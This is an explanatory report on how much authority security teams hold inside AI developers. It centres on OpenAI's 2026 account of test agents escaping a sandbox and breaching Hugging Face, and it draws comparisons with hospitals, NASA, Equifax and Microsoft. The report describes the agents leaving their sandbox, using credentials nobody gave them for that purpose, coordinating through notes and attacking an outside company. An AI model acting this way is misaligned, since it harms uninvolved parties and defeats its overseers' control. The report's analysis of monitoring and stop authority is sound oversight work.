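# Security teams' authority inside AI developers and its effect on how early warnings are handled

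## What authority can a security team have inside an AI developer?

An AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Like other technology companies, AI developers have a security team, which protects systems, models, data and people against intrusion, theft and misuse, and responds to alerts. The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for the company's security programme. The large developers also have a safety team, which assesses and reduces the harm a model itself could do, including by acting against its instructions.

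How much security teams may decide became a public question in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps to complete a task.) In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In October, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) described a dispute between the two communities over who gets to decide whether AI is safe. A security team can have several kinds of power, and whether a more powerful team would have responded sooner depends a good deal on which kind is meant.

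### What security staff protect, and what safety staff do

The asset unique to an AI developer is its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists weight security and conditions for halting deployment as separate elements that developers' policies share. A policy can therefore make the security team responsible for protecting the weights but give someone else the power to halt a release.

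Code and research results need guarding too. *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report that cited unnamed people close to OpenAI and described stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. Wilkins, drawing on the same reporting for Futurism, mentioned fingerprint scanners at the offices and tighter physical security at the data centres. User data is the more familiar worry. Independent researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws that could have let them view ChatGPT users' chat logs, according to a story DT Next ran as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

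All of this assumes an outside attacker, but a threat can also come from the developer's own model during evaluations, which test what a model can do. Developers often run these tests with some safeguards switched off so that the results reflect the model's full ability. They run them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems and the internet. The security team has to protect both the research infrastructure and outside parties from the model, since an agent that escapes the sandbox may attack a business that has nothing to do with the test.

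Roughly, safety staff ask what a model would do if it could, while security staff ask what anyone or anything can reach. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a safety role, in December 2025, the duties included building threat models, running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs further safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The US standards body NIST makes a similar distinction. CFOtech US paraphrases it as saying that a safe system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Security staff usually ask whether somebody has compromised a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

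*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that AI safety and security developed separately and approach problems differently as a result. The boundary between them was already in dispute when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which Axios covered in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025). Agents have given the dispute practical consequences. An agent that leaves its sandbox has typically exploited a software flaw or used a credential that nobody gave it for that purpose, which is a security breach by any ordinary definition. It has also pursued its task by means its developer did not intend, which is a failure of model behaviour.

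OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly" into the traditional categories of safety or security incident. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes how safety researchers largely saw the events of 2026 as a crisis for alignment (the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend), while security practitioners largely saw them as a failure by companies to take basic precautions.

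The label a company gives an alert determines who responds to it, and even a competent response can miss part of what happened. If an agent uses an administrator's credential, security staff will revoke the credential and fix the vulnerability, but they may never ask why the model went looking for the credential. If a safety researcher notices agents leaving notes for one another, the researcher may file this as an interesting finding about model behaviour, without anyone checking which server holds the notes.

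### The ladder of authority

A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision, as distinct from advising on it. Most people in a company have no decision right over most things that concern them, but they still have some influence, so this section sorts the possibilities into five ranked levels. The examples below come from OpenAI, which published unusually specific rules after the July incident. They are based on the company's own account, and some of the rules were still plans when it published them.

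1. Being informed. OpenAI has connected the automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning to a system that notifies security and research staff, with the goal of a notice within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Someone who receives the notice and has no other power knows about the problem and can do nothing about it.

2. Advising. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The leaders keep the choice.

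3. Being consulted before a decision. OpenAI plans to specify which teams, security and safety among them, must take part in the response when a model misbehaves. Under a rule like that, a manager who decides without hearing the security team has broken procedure. A manager who hears the team out and then overrules it has not.

4. Having to approve. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) the company promised clearer rules on who can approve restarting a run. Whoever holds that right can keep a stopped run stopped simply by withholding a signature.

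5. Stopping work alone. This is stop authority, the decision right to halt a training run, evaluation or release without first obtaining permission. For its most severe alerts OpenAI now pages staff at any hour, and the people it pages may end the experiment in question.

The test for the highest level of authority is whether one person is authorized to pause or terminate access "without convening a committee," as a TechRadar contributor wrote in advice to businesses that use restricted cyber models.

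Approval and stop authority look alike, since both can bring work to a halt, but they apply at different moments. Approval works at a gate, such as a release or a restart, where nothing happens until someone agrees. Stop authority concerns work already under way, where the run continues until someone intervenes and every hour of hesitation favours carrying on. OpenAI's new rule partly reverses that default. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty then counts in favour of stopping. ("Expects" is weaker than "requires", and a good deal may hang on how managers treat the first person who pauses an expensive run for nothing.)

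A security team therefore rarely has the same level of authority over every decision. The same team may be able to cut off a server on its own, but share control of network changes, which need its approval, and only advise on a release date. OpenAI listed the decisions it means to assign more clearly: pausing or terminating activity, isolating systems, imposing containment, notifying affected parties and approving restoration. A security team's authority has to be assessed separately for each decision of this kind.

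Some companies also use risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person to proceed despite a known risk. Risk acceptance does not give the security team power to stop anything, but it requires whoever overrules the team to put their name to the decision. This makes a warning less likely to be dropped because everyone assumed someone else had dealt with it.

### Authority on paper and the means to use it

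Formal authority is of little use to a security team without certain other things, first of all access to logs. A team can have these without formal authority. OpenAI had invested in monitoring its models' reasoning before July 2026, but the monitors did not run on the evaluations from which the agents escaped. OpenAI has since said that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It tested this after the fact, with monitors it had improved in response to the incident, so the result probably overstates how much warning the team would have had. If the claim is right, better monitoring alone might have given the team a day's warning, without any new decision rights.

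Security teams also need tools to exercise their authority, because a responder may be allowed to stop a run but have no reliable way to do it. In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing the means to find and halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task.

Staffing and budget also matter, because a team with the authority to stop runs but too few people to read its alerts will seldom use that authority. After the incident, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work and accepted delays to its research. Top management usually decides on reallocations of that scale, whatever rights the security team has over individual runs.

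A security team's access to the board depends on its reporting line, the chain of managers it answers to, up to the chief executive or the board. At OpenAI, a board-level Safety and Security Committee oversees security practices. Such a committee can help most when the chief executive wants to proceed despite a warning, but a CISO who can reach it only through the chief executive effectively has no access to it then.

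### From early warning to action

An early warning is an alert, observation or staff complaint that precedes an incident and points to its cause. Five things have to happen before the warning is useful.

At OpenAI, AI systems triage almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, but people remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

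Next, someone must recognise the signal as serious. This is arguably the hardest step, because security staff see many alerts that come to nothing, and a new kind of danger does not resemble the old ones. OpenAI addresses this by listing in advance which behaviours count as serious. Its draft list of triggers includes attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security controls.

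The next step is escalation, which means passing the warning to someone with more power to act on it. How long this takes depends on the reporting line and on whether the next person in it can be reached at night.

Someone must then decide what to do. Besides stopping the run or letting it continue, they can isolate the system, monitor it more closely, or accept the risk on the record. Letting the run continue while waiting for more information is also a decision, even if nobody remembers making it.

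Last, someone must carry out a decision to stop a model. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads involving the family of internal research models behind the incident, but that it found another version on 29 July and had to shut that down too.

The on-call responder, the person on duty who receives an alert and makes the first decision about it, may go through most of these steps alone in a few minutes. Authority matters most at the point of decision. It can also make escalation unnecessary, because a responder with stop authority does not need to find anyone more senior. It does little for detection, but it may indirectly affect recognition, because people who have learned that their warnings are not acted on may stop examining ambiguous signals closely.

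### Three explanations of a missed warning

When a company misses a warning, there are three rival accounts of what went wrong, and they call for different remedies.

One explanation is that the warning was visible, perhaps in several places, but no one who saw it understood what it meant. OpenAI has said that the significance of its agents' messages to one another was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. If this is right, more authority would not have helped, because people do not use a power to stop when they see no reason to. Better logs, clearer triggers and closer contact between safety and security staff would be more useful investments.

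Alternatively, someone may have recognised the warning but lacked the power to act on it. Evidence for this would be that someone wanted to stop a run but had to ask permission and got no answer in time, or did not know whether stopping it was allowed. OpenAI's promise of clearer rules on who can stop a run suggests that the earlier rules left some doubt, although a company might well clarify its rules even if that doubt had caused no problems. Moving decision rights to the security team would help most if this explanation is correct.

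A warning may also reach people who have the power to act but have reasons not to. According to DT Next, two OpenAI employees anonymously told The New York Times that they had emailed executives about poor monitoring of model tests and received the reply that the tests must move quickly to keep releases on time. The Times viewed messages in which they raised the concern. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes security concerns seriously. If deadlines were the problem, giving someone new authority to decide would help only if that person is not responsible for the deadline or is free to ignore it.

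The last two accounts can describe the same event, in which the junior person had no power because the senior person kept it, and the senior person had a release to ship. They differ on whether the warning reached the senior person. It also matters who is giving the account, because "nobody could have known" is the least embarrassing explanation for a company, and an employee who gave a warning has good reason to remember it as clear.

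These accounts are hard to tell apart, partly because prevented incidents seldom become public. When a security engineer correctly stops a run, there is no breach and usually no report. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is an exception, describing how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it saw new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. But companies choose which of these incidents to disclose, and outsiders cannot count the rest. Outsiders also cannot count the false alarms that looked just as serious as the alert that preceded a real incident, and without that count they cannot judge whether the responders were careless or unlucky. Even the number of known incidents is misleading, since a better security team finds more of them.

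The other difficulty is that authority usually comes with other changes. A chief executive who gives the security team the right to stop a run is also likely to fund it and back it in an argument. After July 2026 OpenAI promised clearer decision rights, and in the same weeks it expanded monitoring, rebuilt its sandboxes, moved staff and paused some training. If its next early warning gets a faster response, it will be very hard to tell which change was responsible.

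## Does giving security or safety staff more authority prevent incidents in other industries?

Evidence from other industries is limited, although companies outside AI have employed security chiefs for decades, and spaceflight and medicine have argued over the powers of safety staff for even longer. Several statistical studies relate the standing of technology and security leaders to data breaches, but they disagree about the direction of the effect, and none measures whether those leaders had the right to make a particular decision. A randomised trial in Australian hospitals gave staff the right to raise an alarm without asking permission and found no clear benefit. Accident inquiries have called for stronger and more independent safety staff, but each based its recommendation on a single disaster.

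### Reporting lines, top executives and board committees

Many CISOs report to the chief information officer (CIO), the executive who runs the company's IT. The usual objection is that a CIO has to keep systems running and projects on schedule, and may not welcome a subordinate who wants to interrupt either.

Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of a Good Relationship between the Internal Audit and Information Security Functions*, tested one possible benefit of moving the CISO out of IT, which is a better relationship between the security team and internal audit (the department that checks a company's own controls). This relationship was better where the CISO reported independently of IT and where management supported security. Companies with better relationships reported more control weaknesses and more cases of staff breaking the rules. They also detected more security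 incidents, both before and after the incidents had caused material harm.

In this study, the reporting line affects detection only indirectly, through relations with the auditors. *Cybersecurity in Accounting Research* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2022), a review of 39 studies, reports that the researchers fitted a path model to survey data. A path model estimates a chain of associations (here from reporting line to good relations to detection), but the researchers choose the direction of the chain based on their theory. A company that already cares about security may well, for that reason, move its CISO out of IT, get on with its auditors and buy better detection tools.

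Incidents found before harm and incidents found after harm both rose with the security team's independence. If independence simply helped the team catch trouble sooner, incidents found after harm should have fallen. The results fit a team that detects more incidents overall better than they fit a team that prevents more, though a rise in early catches is still worth having. Good relations are also already fairly common, at least by companies' own account. In *Natural Allies*, a report from the Institute of Internal Auditors, 75% of 392 respondents to a 2025 survey rated the relationship effective or very effective.

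The main evidence on top management concerns technology executives in general, not security executives specifically. *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* (Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found that breaches were less likely at companies with an IT executive in the top management team. An earlier version of the analysis, in Kwon's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets* (2010), gives some indication of how firm the result is.

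Kwon searched news services for breaches between 2003 and 2008 at 1,462 companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US firms, and found 232. At 283 of the companies, a pay database listed someone with a title such as CIO, chief security officer or CISO among the top five to nine executives. Having such an executive in one year was associated with about 31% lower odds of a reported breach in the next (logistic regression coefficient −0.37, standard error 0.215). A conventional 95% interval runs from 55% lower odds to 5% higher, so the data are compatible with no effect. The association was stronger for weaknesses in IT controls, which external auditors assess, with odds about half as high.

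Even the stronger figure needs care because it adjusts for a company's profitability and its industry's reliance on IT equipment, but not for the company's size. It also groups CIOs with CISOs, although the CIO is often the manager whose deadlines a CISO has to contest. Kwon acknowledged that the thesis does not deal directly with reporting lines. It measures rank, and a high-ranking executive may not have the authority to stop anything.

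Kwon's most useful finding for security teams may be that companies whose IT executives changed more often than their other executives were more likely to have a breach the following year. Giving a post the authority to make decisions is presumably less useful when the person in it changes often.

A company's board can also hold this authority. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) compared companies with and without a technology committee between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. This association was due to recently formed committees and external attacks, and the likelihood of a breach fell as a committee became more established. Share prices also fell less after an external breach if the company had a committee.

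Boards may set up technology committees when they are already worried, and the committees may eventually help. But many of these committees have little to do with security. *What is the role of the board‐level technology committee?* reports that under half of 50 committee charters included operational risk, the category that covers breaches. Most of the committees concentrated on product strategy, so they are little help to a CISO with an urgent warning.

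*Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank's doctoral thesis at Drexel University, has the largest of these samples, with 70,606 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2004 to 2021 and 1,080 confirmed breaches. Across companies, most forms of board oversight were associated with more breaches, which Frank attributes to companies strengthening oversight after an attack. When Frank compared each company with itself over time, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches. This comparison removes fixed differences between companies, such as a line of business that always attracts attackers.

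That is about the best statistical evidence in favour of formal oversight, but it may partly reflect when companies create committees. Breaches were rare, at roughly one for every 65 firm-years, so a company that creates a committee because of a breach will probably have fewer breaches in the next few years whatever the committee does. Comparing a company with itself does not remove that effect.

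### Why a stronger team can record more incidents

The number of incidents on a company's record depends on how many occur, but also on how many the company notices and how many it admits to:

recorded incidents = incidents that occur × share detected × share reported

Giving a security team more authority could reduce the number of intrusions and raise the shares that are detected and reported. Suppose a company has ten intrusions in a year, and detects and reports four. It then allows its security team to install monitoring anywhere and take suspect servers offline. The next year there are eight intrusions, and the team detects and reports six. The number of intrusions has fallen by 20%, but the number reported has risen by 50%.

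In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital nursing units. She found higher rates of detected errors in the better-led units, where she had expected fewer errors. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to talk about their mistakes.

Research on companies has the same ambiguity, and researchers have interpreted both more and fewer reported breaches as good results. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker studied S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2013 in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ when it comes to Data Security Breaches?* They found that companies reported more breaches if their chief executive had IT expertise, but fewer if their chief financial officer did. They interpreted the first result as a sign of better detection and the second as a sign of better prevention. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise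 on Reported Data Security Breaches*, by the same researchers, used data up to 2017 and found that companies whose chief executive had IT expertise reported fewer breaches. Each interpretation is plausible alone, but if a rise means better detection and a fall means better prevention, no result could count against the executives.

Companies also choose which attacks to disclose. Haapamäki and Sihvonen describe a study by Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) in which share prices barely reacted to attacks that companies disclosed but fell significantly in response to attacks they had withheld. The cases missing from the data may therefore be the more serious ones, and a company with a strong security team may be less able to withhold them.

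Incidents can also lead companies to add oversight. According to a summary by the American Accounting Association, *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance in Audit Committee Charters*, companies that had suffered breaches were more likely to write IT oversight into the duties of their audit committees. Anyone who compared charters and breaches without checking the dates might wrongly conclude that oversight causes breaches.

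Better measures than the raw count include how long an intruder went unnoticed, what share of incidents the team stopped before they did harm, and how much damage a typical incident caused. These can mislead too. For example, a security team that logs every blocked login attempt as an incident will appear to stop nearly everything in time.

### A hospital trial of the right to call for help

Authority would have to be assigned at random to separate its effect from that of the kind of organisation that grants it. Hillman, Chen and colleagues came close to this in the MERIT trial, published in The Lancet in 2005 as *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*.

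Patients who suffer a cardiac arrest in hospital often show signs of trouble hours beforehand. Traditionally, a nurse who noticed these signs would call a junior doctor, who might call a more senior one. In hospitals with a medical emergency team, any member of staff can call the team directly if a patient meets one of a list of criteria, such as a heart rate below 40 or above 140 beats a minute. Staff can also call the team because they are seriously worried about a patient, even if no reading is out of range.

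The researchers randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a new emergency team that staff had the right to call, while the other 11 carried on as before. After four months of preparation, they measured the results for six months. Staff in the hospitals with the new teams called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 times in the others. But the main outcome, the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care, hardly differed. It was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new teams and 5.86 in the others, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64).

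The trial also measured how often staff did not use this power. In the 12 hospitals, staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly, even though the hospitals had defined the warning signs in advance and nobody needed permission to act on them.

The right to call may still make a difference, because outcomes varied so much between hospitals that the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell during the trial across the two groups combined, so the hospitals without the new teams may have been improving for other reasons. In a later analysis of the same data, Chen and colleagues (2009) found fewer arrests and unexpected deaths where staff made a larger share of their calls early. However, early calling was not randomly assigned, and well-run hospitals may be better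 both at calling early and at preventing arrests and deaths.

The figure for unused calls is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that giving people a power does not ensure they will use it. A nurse may fear looking foolish in front of specialists, may not want to bypass the patient's own doctor, or may think the patient will settle. Changing the rules removes none of these reasons. An on-call responder deciding whether to shut down an important system is in a similar position, but a needless shutdown can harm a company far more than a needless call to an emergency team harms a hospital. Staff at companies are therefore, if anything, likely to leave such powers unused more often.

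The researchers could calculate the 30% only because they checked patients' records for occasions when staff should have called. A company cannot calculate its own percentage if it logs the shutdowns its security team orders but not the alerts that qualified for a shutdown.

### Challenger, Columbia and who defines an anomaly

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold because they were worried about the rubber seals in the booster joints. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

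In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly kept to NASA's rules, and that working engineers had accepted damage to the seals along with their managers. Her account complicates the common reading that the engineers knew and the managers overruled them. Hot gas had damaged the seals on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to think the margin of safety was still adequate, and went on flying. Everyone came to expect damage that the design did not allow for. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that a group gradually accepts departures from its own standards as normal because nothing terrible has followed from them so far.

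If Vaughan is right, authority to stop launches would have made little difference for most of the years before the accident, because the people closest to the seals saw no reason to use it. Some of them did see a reason on the evening before the accident, and the authority might have prevented it then.

Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, after foam from its fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing during the flight, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had come off so often before that managers treated it as a maintenance issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, drew on Vaughan's work on Challenger and saw the same process again. It also found that NASA's safety staff still depended for money on the programmes they were checking, although the agency was supposed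 to have made them more independent after Challenger.

The board recommended an independent technical authority within NASA. This body would own the shuttle's technical requirements, and nobody else could grant a waiver from them, which amounts to a monopoly on risk acceptance. It would verify launch readiness for itself. It would get its money from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would also decide what counted as an anomalous event. That last power is easy to overlook, but it is probably the one that addresses Vaughan's problem most directly. Deviance becomes normal when people reclassify it, and the board wanted to take the classifying away from managers with a launch date. (It would not help if the independent engineers got used to the foam as well.)

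The board cited the US Navy's submarine safety programme as a positive example because it keeps technical approval separate from the managers who run projects. The Navy set up the programme after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, and in the four decades up to the board's report it lost no submarine that the programme had certified. But the Navy tightened its design and inspection standards at the same time, so this record cannot be attributed to the separation alone.

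NASA adopted a version of the board's idea. In an early test of it in June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of a remaining foam hazard. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections and did not press them further. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

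On that occasion, independent authority let the safety staff record an objection and required the head of the agency to accept the risk in his own name. This was better than in 2003, when the engineers' concern never properly reached the top. The flight landed safely, but one safe landing doesn't show whether the safety staff or the head of the agency judged the risk correctly.

### Equifax and Microsoft

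Attackers took the personal data of 148 million people from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, in 2017. The Republican majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published a report on the breach in December 2018. Its main conclusions were that Equifax could have prevented the breach entirely and had put growth ahead of data security, according to *Equifax Breach “Entirely Preventable”* (Dissent, 2018), on the news site DataBreaches.Net. The committee's Democratic staff issued their own recommendations, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*.

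Equifax's security chief reported to the chief legal officer rather than the head of IT, an arrangement that dated from a falling-out between earlier holders of the security and IT posts. The committee's staff concluded that this arrangement had done harm, contrary to the usual argument for independence. The security team wrote the policies and the IT department had to carry them out, but nobody was clearly responsible for making sure that it did.

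In March 2017, Equifax's security team told staff to fix a flaw in Apache Struts, a common piece of web software, within 48 hours. Nobody fixed it on the system that handled consumers' disputes, and attackers got in through that system in May and stayed for 76 days. A device that should have inspected the system's traffic could not read it because a security certificate had expired 19 months earlier. When staff replaced the certificate on 29 July, they saw suspicious traffic almost immediately, and they took the system offline the next day.

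The team could therefore give an order but could not check whether anyone had obeyed it. Once staff could see the attack, they shut the system down within a day. This seems to support better tools and closer ties with IT at least as much as it supports more authority. The findings of Steinbart and colleagues give reason to hope that independence from IT can stop a CIO from burying a warning, but it can also cut the security chief off from the people who have to act. After the breach, Equifax had its new CISO report to the chief executive, who can give orders to both IT and legal.

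Microsoft had plenty of security staff, but in the summer of 2023 hackers linked to China used one of its signing keys to forge credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, published its review of the intrusion in April 2024. The early warning came from a customer, the State Department, whose security staff noticed unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it, but it had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021 after a manual replacement caused an outage.

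In the decision about the keys, keeping the service running took priority over a security task with no visible benefit. This is a small example of the conflict of interest that people worry about when a CISO reports to a CIO. The board judged the intrusion preventable and blamed a corporate culture that gave too little weight to security investment and risk management. It addressed its recommendations on culture to the chief executive and the directors, and urged them to consider delaying new features until security had improved.

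In May 2024, Microsoft expanded a security programme it had launched in November 2023. It appointed deputy CISOs for its engineering groups, tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals, and had top leadership review progress weekly and the board quarterly. Microsoft tried to place people responsible for risk alongside its engineers, whereas Equifax had separated security from IT.

It is hard to tell how well this has worked. In July 2025 attackers broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that the customers ran themselves. Microsoft's first fix had been incomplete. Neither one such episode nor a year without one would show whether the reorganisation worked. Several changes also came at once, as at OpenAI after July 2026, so it would be hard to credit even a clear improvement to the deputies.

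### The case against more authority

Security staff depend on colleagues who can find ways around them. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with more than a hundred employees of a large multinational. Many cared about security, but when an official measure made their work too difficult, they devised substitutes that seemed reasonable to them, often without the security team knowing.

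A team with more power to say no could therefore learn less about problems. If telling the security team about a problem regularly delays a project by two weeks, people on the project will learn to describe their problems in milder terms. Senior managers would find this hard to notice, because fewer warnings and recorded incidents look like progress. Authority to stop work probably works best where the delay doesn't hurt the people who report the problem, and few companies can promise that.

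From an employer's point of view, a chief information security officer (CISO) may also want too much security. Haapamäki and Sihvonen summarise a theoretical paper by Gordon and colleagues (2008) that assumes a CISO naturally tends to overinvest and suggests that companies use security audits to limit the CISO's power. In an earlier model, Gordon and Loeb (2002) concluded that a company should generally spend only a small fraction of its expected loss on protecting information. These conclusions come from mathematical models that count only the company's own losses. Gordon and colleagues (2015) later extended the 2002 model to include damage to outsiders, and found that companies that ignore such damage will almost certainly underinvest. An overcautious CISO would then at least partly correct for an employer that is not cautious enough, so how much power the CISO should have depends partly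 on who would bear the damage.

The recommendations of inquiries have a different weakness, because investigators begin work only after something has gone wrong. Nobody investigates companies whose CISO reports to the CIO but that have had no serious breach. If half of all large companies have an awkward reporting line, about half of those that suffer a breach will have one too, even if reporting lines make no difference. A diligent investigator will find the reporting line and list it as a cause.

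Hindsight also makes the decisive warning look clearer than it was. The Columbia board found that foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable images, and no earlier foam strike had brought a shuttle down. A safety officer who had grounded the fleet over foam in the 1990s would have been right about the danger, but would have had to defend the decision against a long run of successful flights.

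The MERIT researchers avoided both difficulties by choosing their criteria before the trial began and measuring outcomes across all admissions, including those where nothing went wrong. Their result therefore probably deserves more weight than the inquiries' recommendations in judging whether a new power will do much good by itself, even though hospital wards are very different from data centres.

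## Who makes the security decisions at the leading AI developers?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision to release a model. An internal group advises him, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy has given release decisions jointly to its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Neither company's release rules give the CISO a vote. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to interrupt a running test. Both companies have published much less about who may make that decision than about releases.

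### OpenAI's route from test results to a release

OpenAI's rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in a second version dated April 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical capability if it could create a new kind of danger.

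Before a release, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can recommend deeper research. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report must list how harm could occur, the protection against each type of harm, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more evaluation, or finds the protection inadequate and proposes something better.

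All of these recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. An identifiable person is therefore responsible for accepting the risk, which was not the case with Equifax's unpatched server.

The framework also allows OpenAI's leaders to decide without the SAG's participation, and states that the group cannot "filibuster". This puts the SAG at advising on the ladder of authority described earlier, below a right to be consulted, because a chief executive who skips the group has broken no rule. The clause has some justification, since a group that can always ask for one more evaluation could hold up a release indefinitely without arguing against it, and leaders may sometimes need to halt something before the group can meet. But the clause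 also lets leaders go ahead without hearing the group's objections.

The only decision the SAG makes itself is whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. This could matter a good deal for research models, whose status is often ambiguous. A determined SAG might use this power to bring a model under review that a research team would prefer to treat as an experiment.

The group's independence is limited in other ways. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and provides the resources for carrying out the framework. Leadership could decline to reappoint members who object too often. The Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to be free of this kind of dependence. The framework also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. This is reasonable for most releases but may discourage the group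 from recommending a long delay.

### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) dates from May 2024 and oversees major releases, according to the company (OpenAI, 2025). *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman, the chief executive and an original member, left the committee that September. He therefore no longer sits on the body that checks his decisions. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

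Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can see how the process works, review decisions, and require reports from OpenAI's leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general set out the terms on which she would not oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Under those terms, the SSC can go further and require safety measures, including halting a release, even one that the company's own thresholds would permit.

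The SSC therefore has stop authority over releases, but can use it only if the committee learns of a problem in time. The framework's decision rules let the committee ask for information but do not give the SAG or the CISO a right to bring disagreements to it. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns. They can also request a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information. Somebody who suspects that a test is going wrong would need a quicker route.

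The framework's nearest equivalent is a fast track for risks of severe harm that develop rapidly. The SAG then handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the leadership. This would be useful once someone has recognised the danger, but the fast track still goes through the SAG and the chief executive.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would go over the incident with its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Safety Advisory Group (SAG) once it had completed its own review. That order is sensible for learning lessons, but it also suggests that boards usually become involved after the people on duty have made the most important decisions.

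### Models still in training or testing

OpenAI's framework is mainly about deployment. A model with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but only a model with Critical capability must also have them during development. OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025. It first gave a model that label on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, when it concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

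When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had not placed any model in the category for which the framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI described the model behind most of the activity as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. The framework does cover agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems, and OpenAI can choose a checkpoint to review during development if its forecasts justify it. It is debatable whether either provision applies to a prototype undergoing tests, though the SAG could have settled the question if asked.

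OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, has a similar limit. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but the sentence does not name the approver. OpenAI must document why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations, which should make it harder to leave the group out. For the rest of its deployment governance, the newer framework refers back to the older one.

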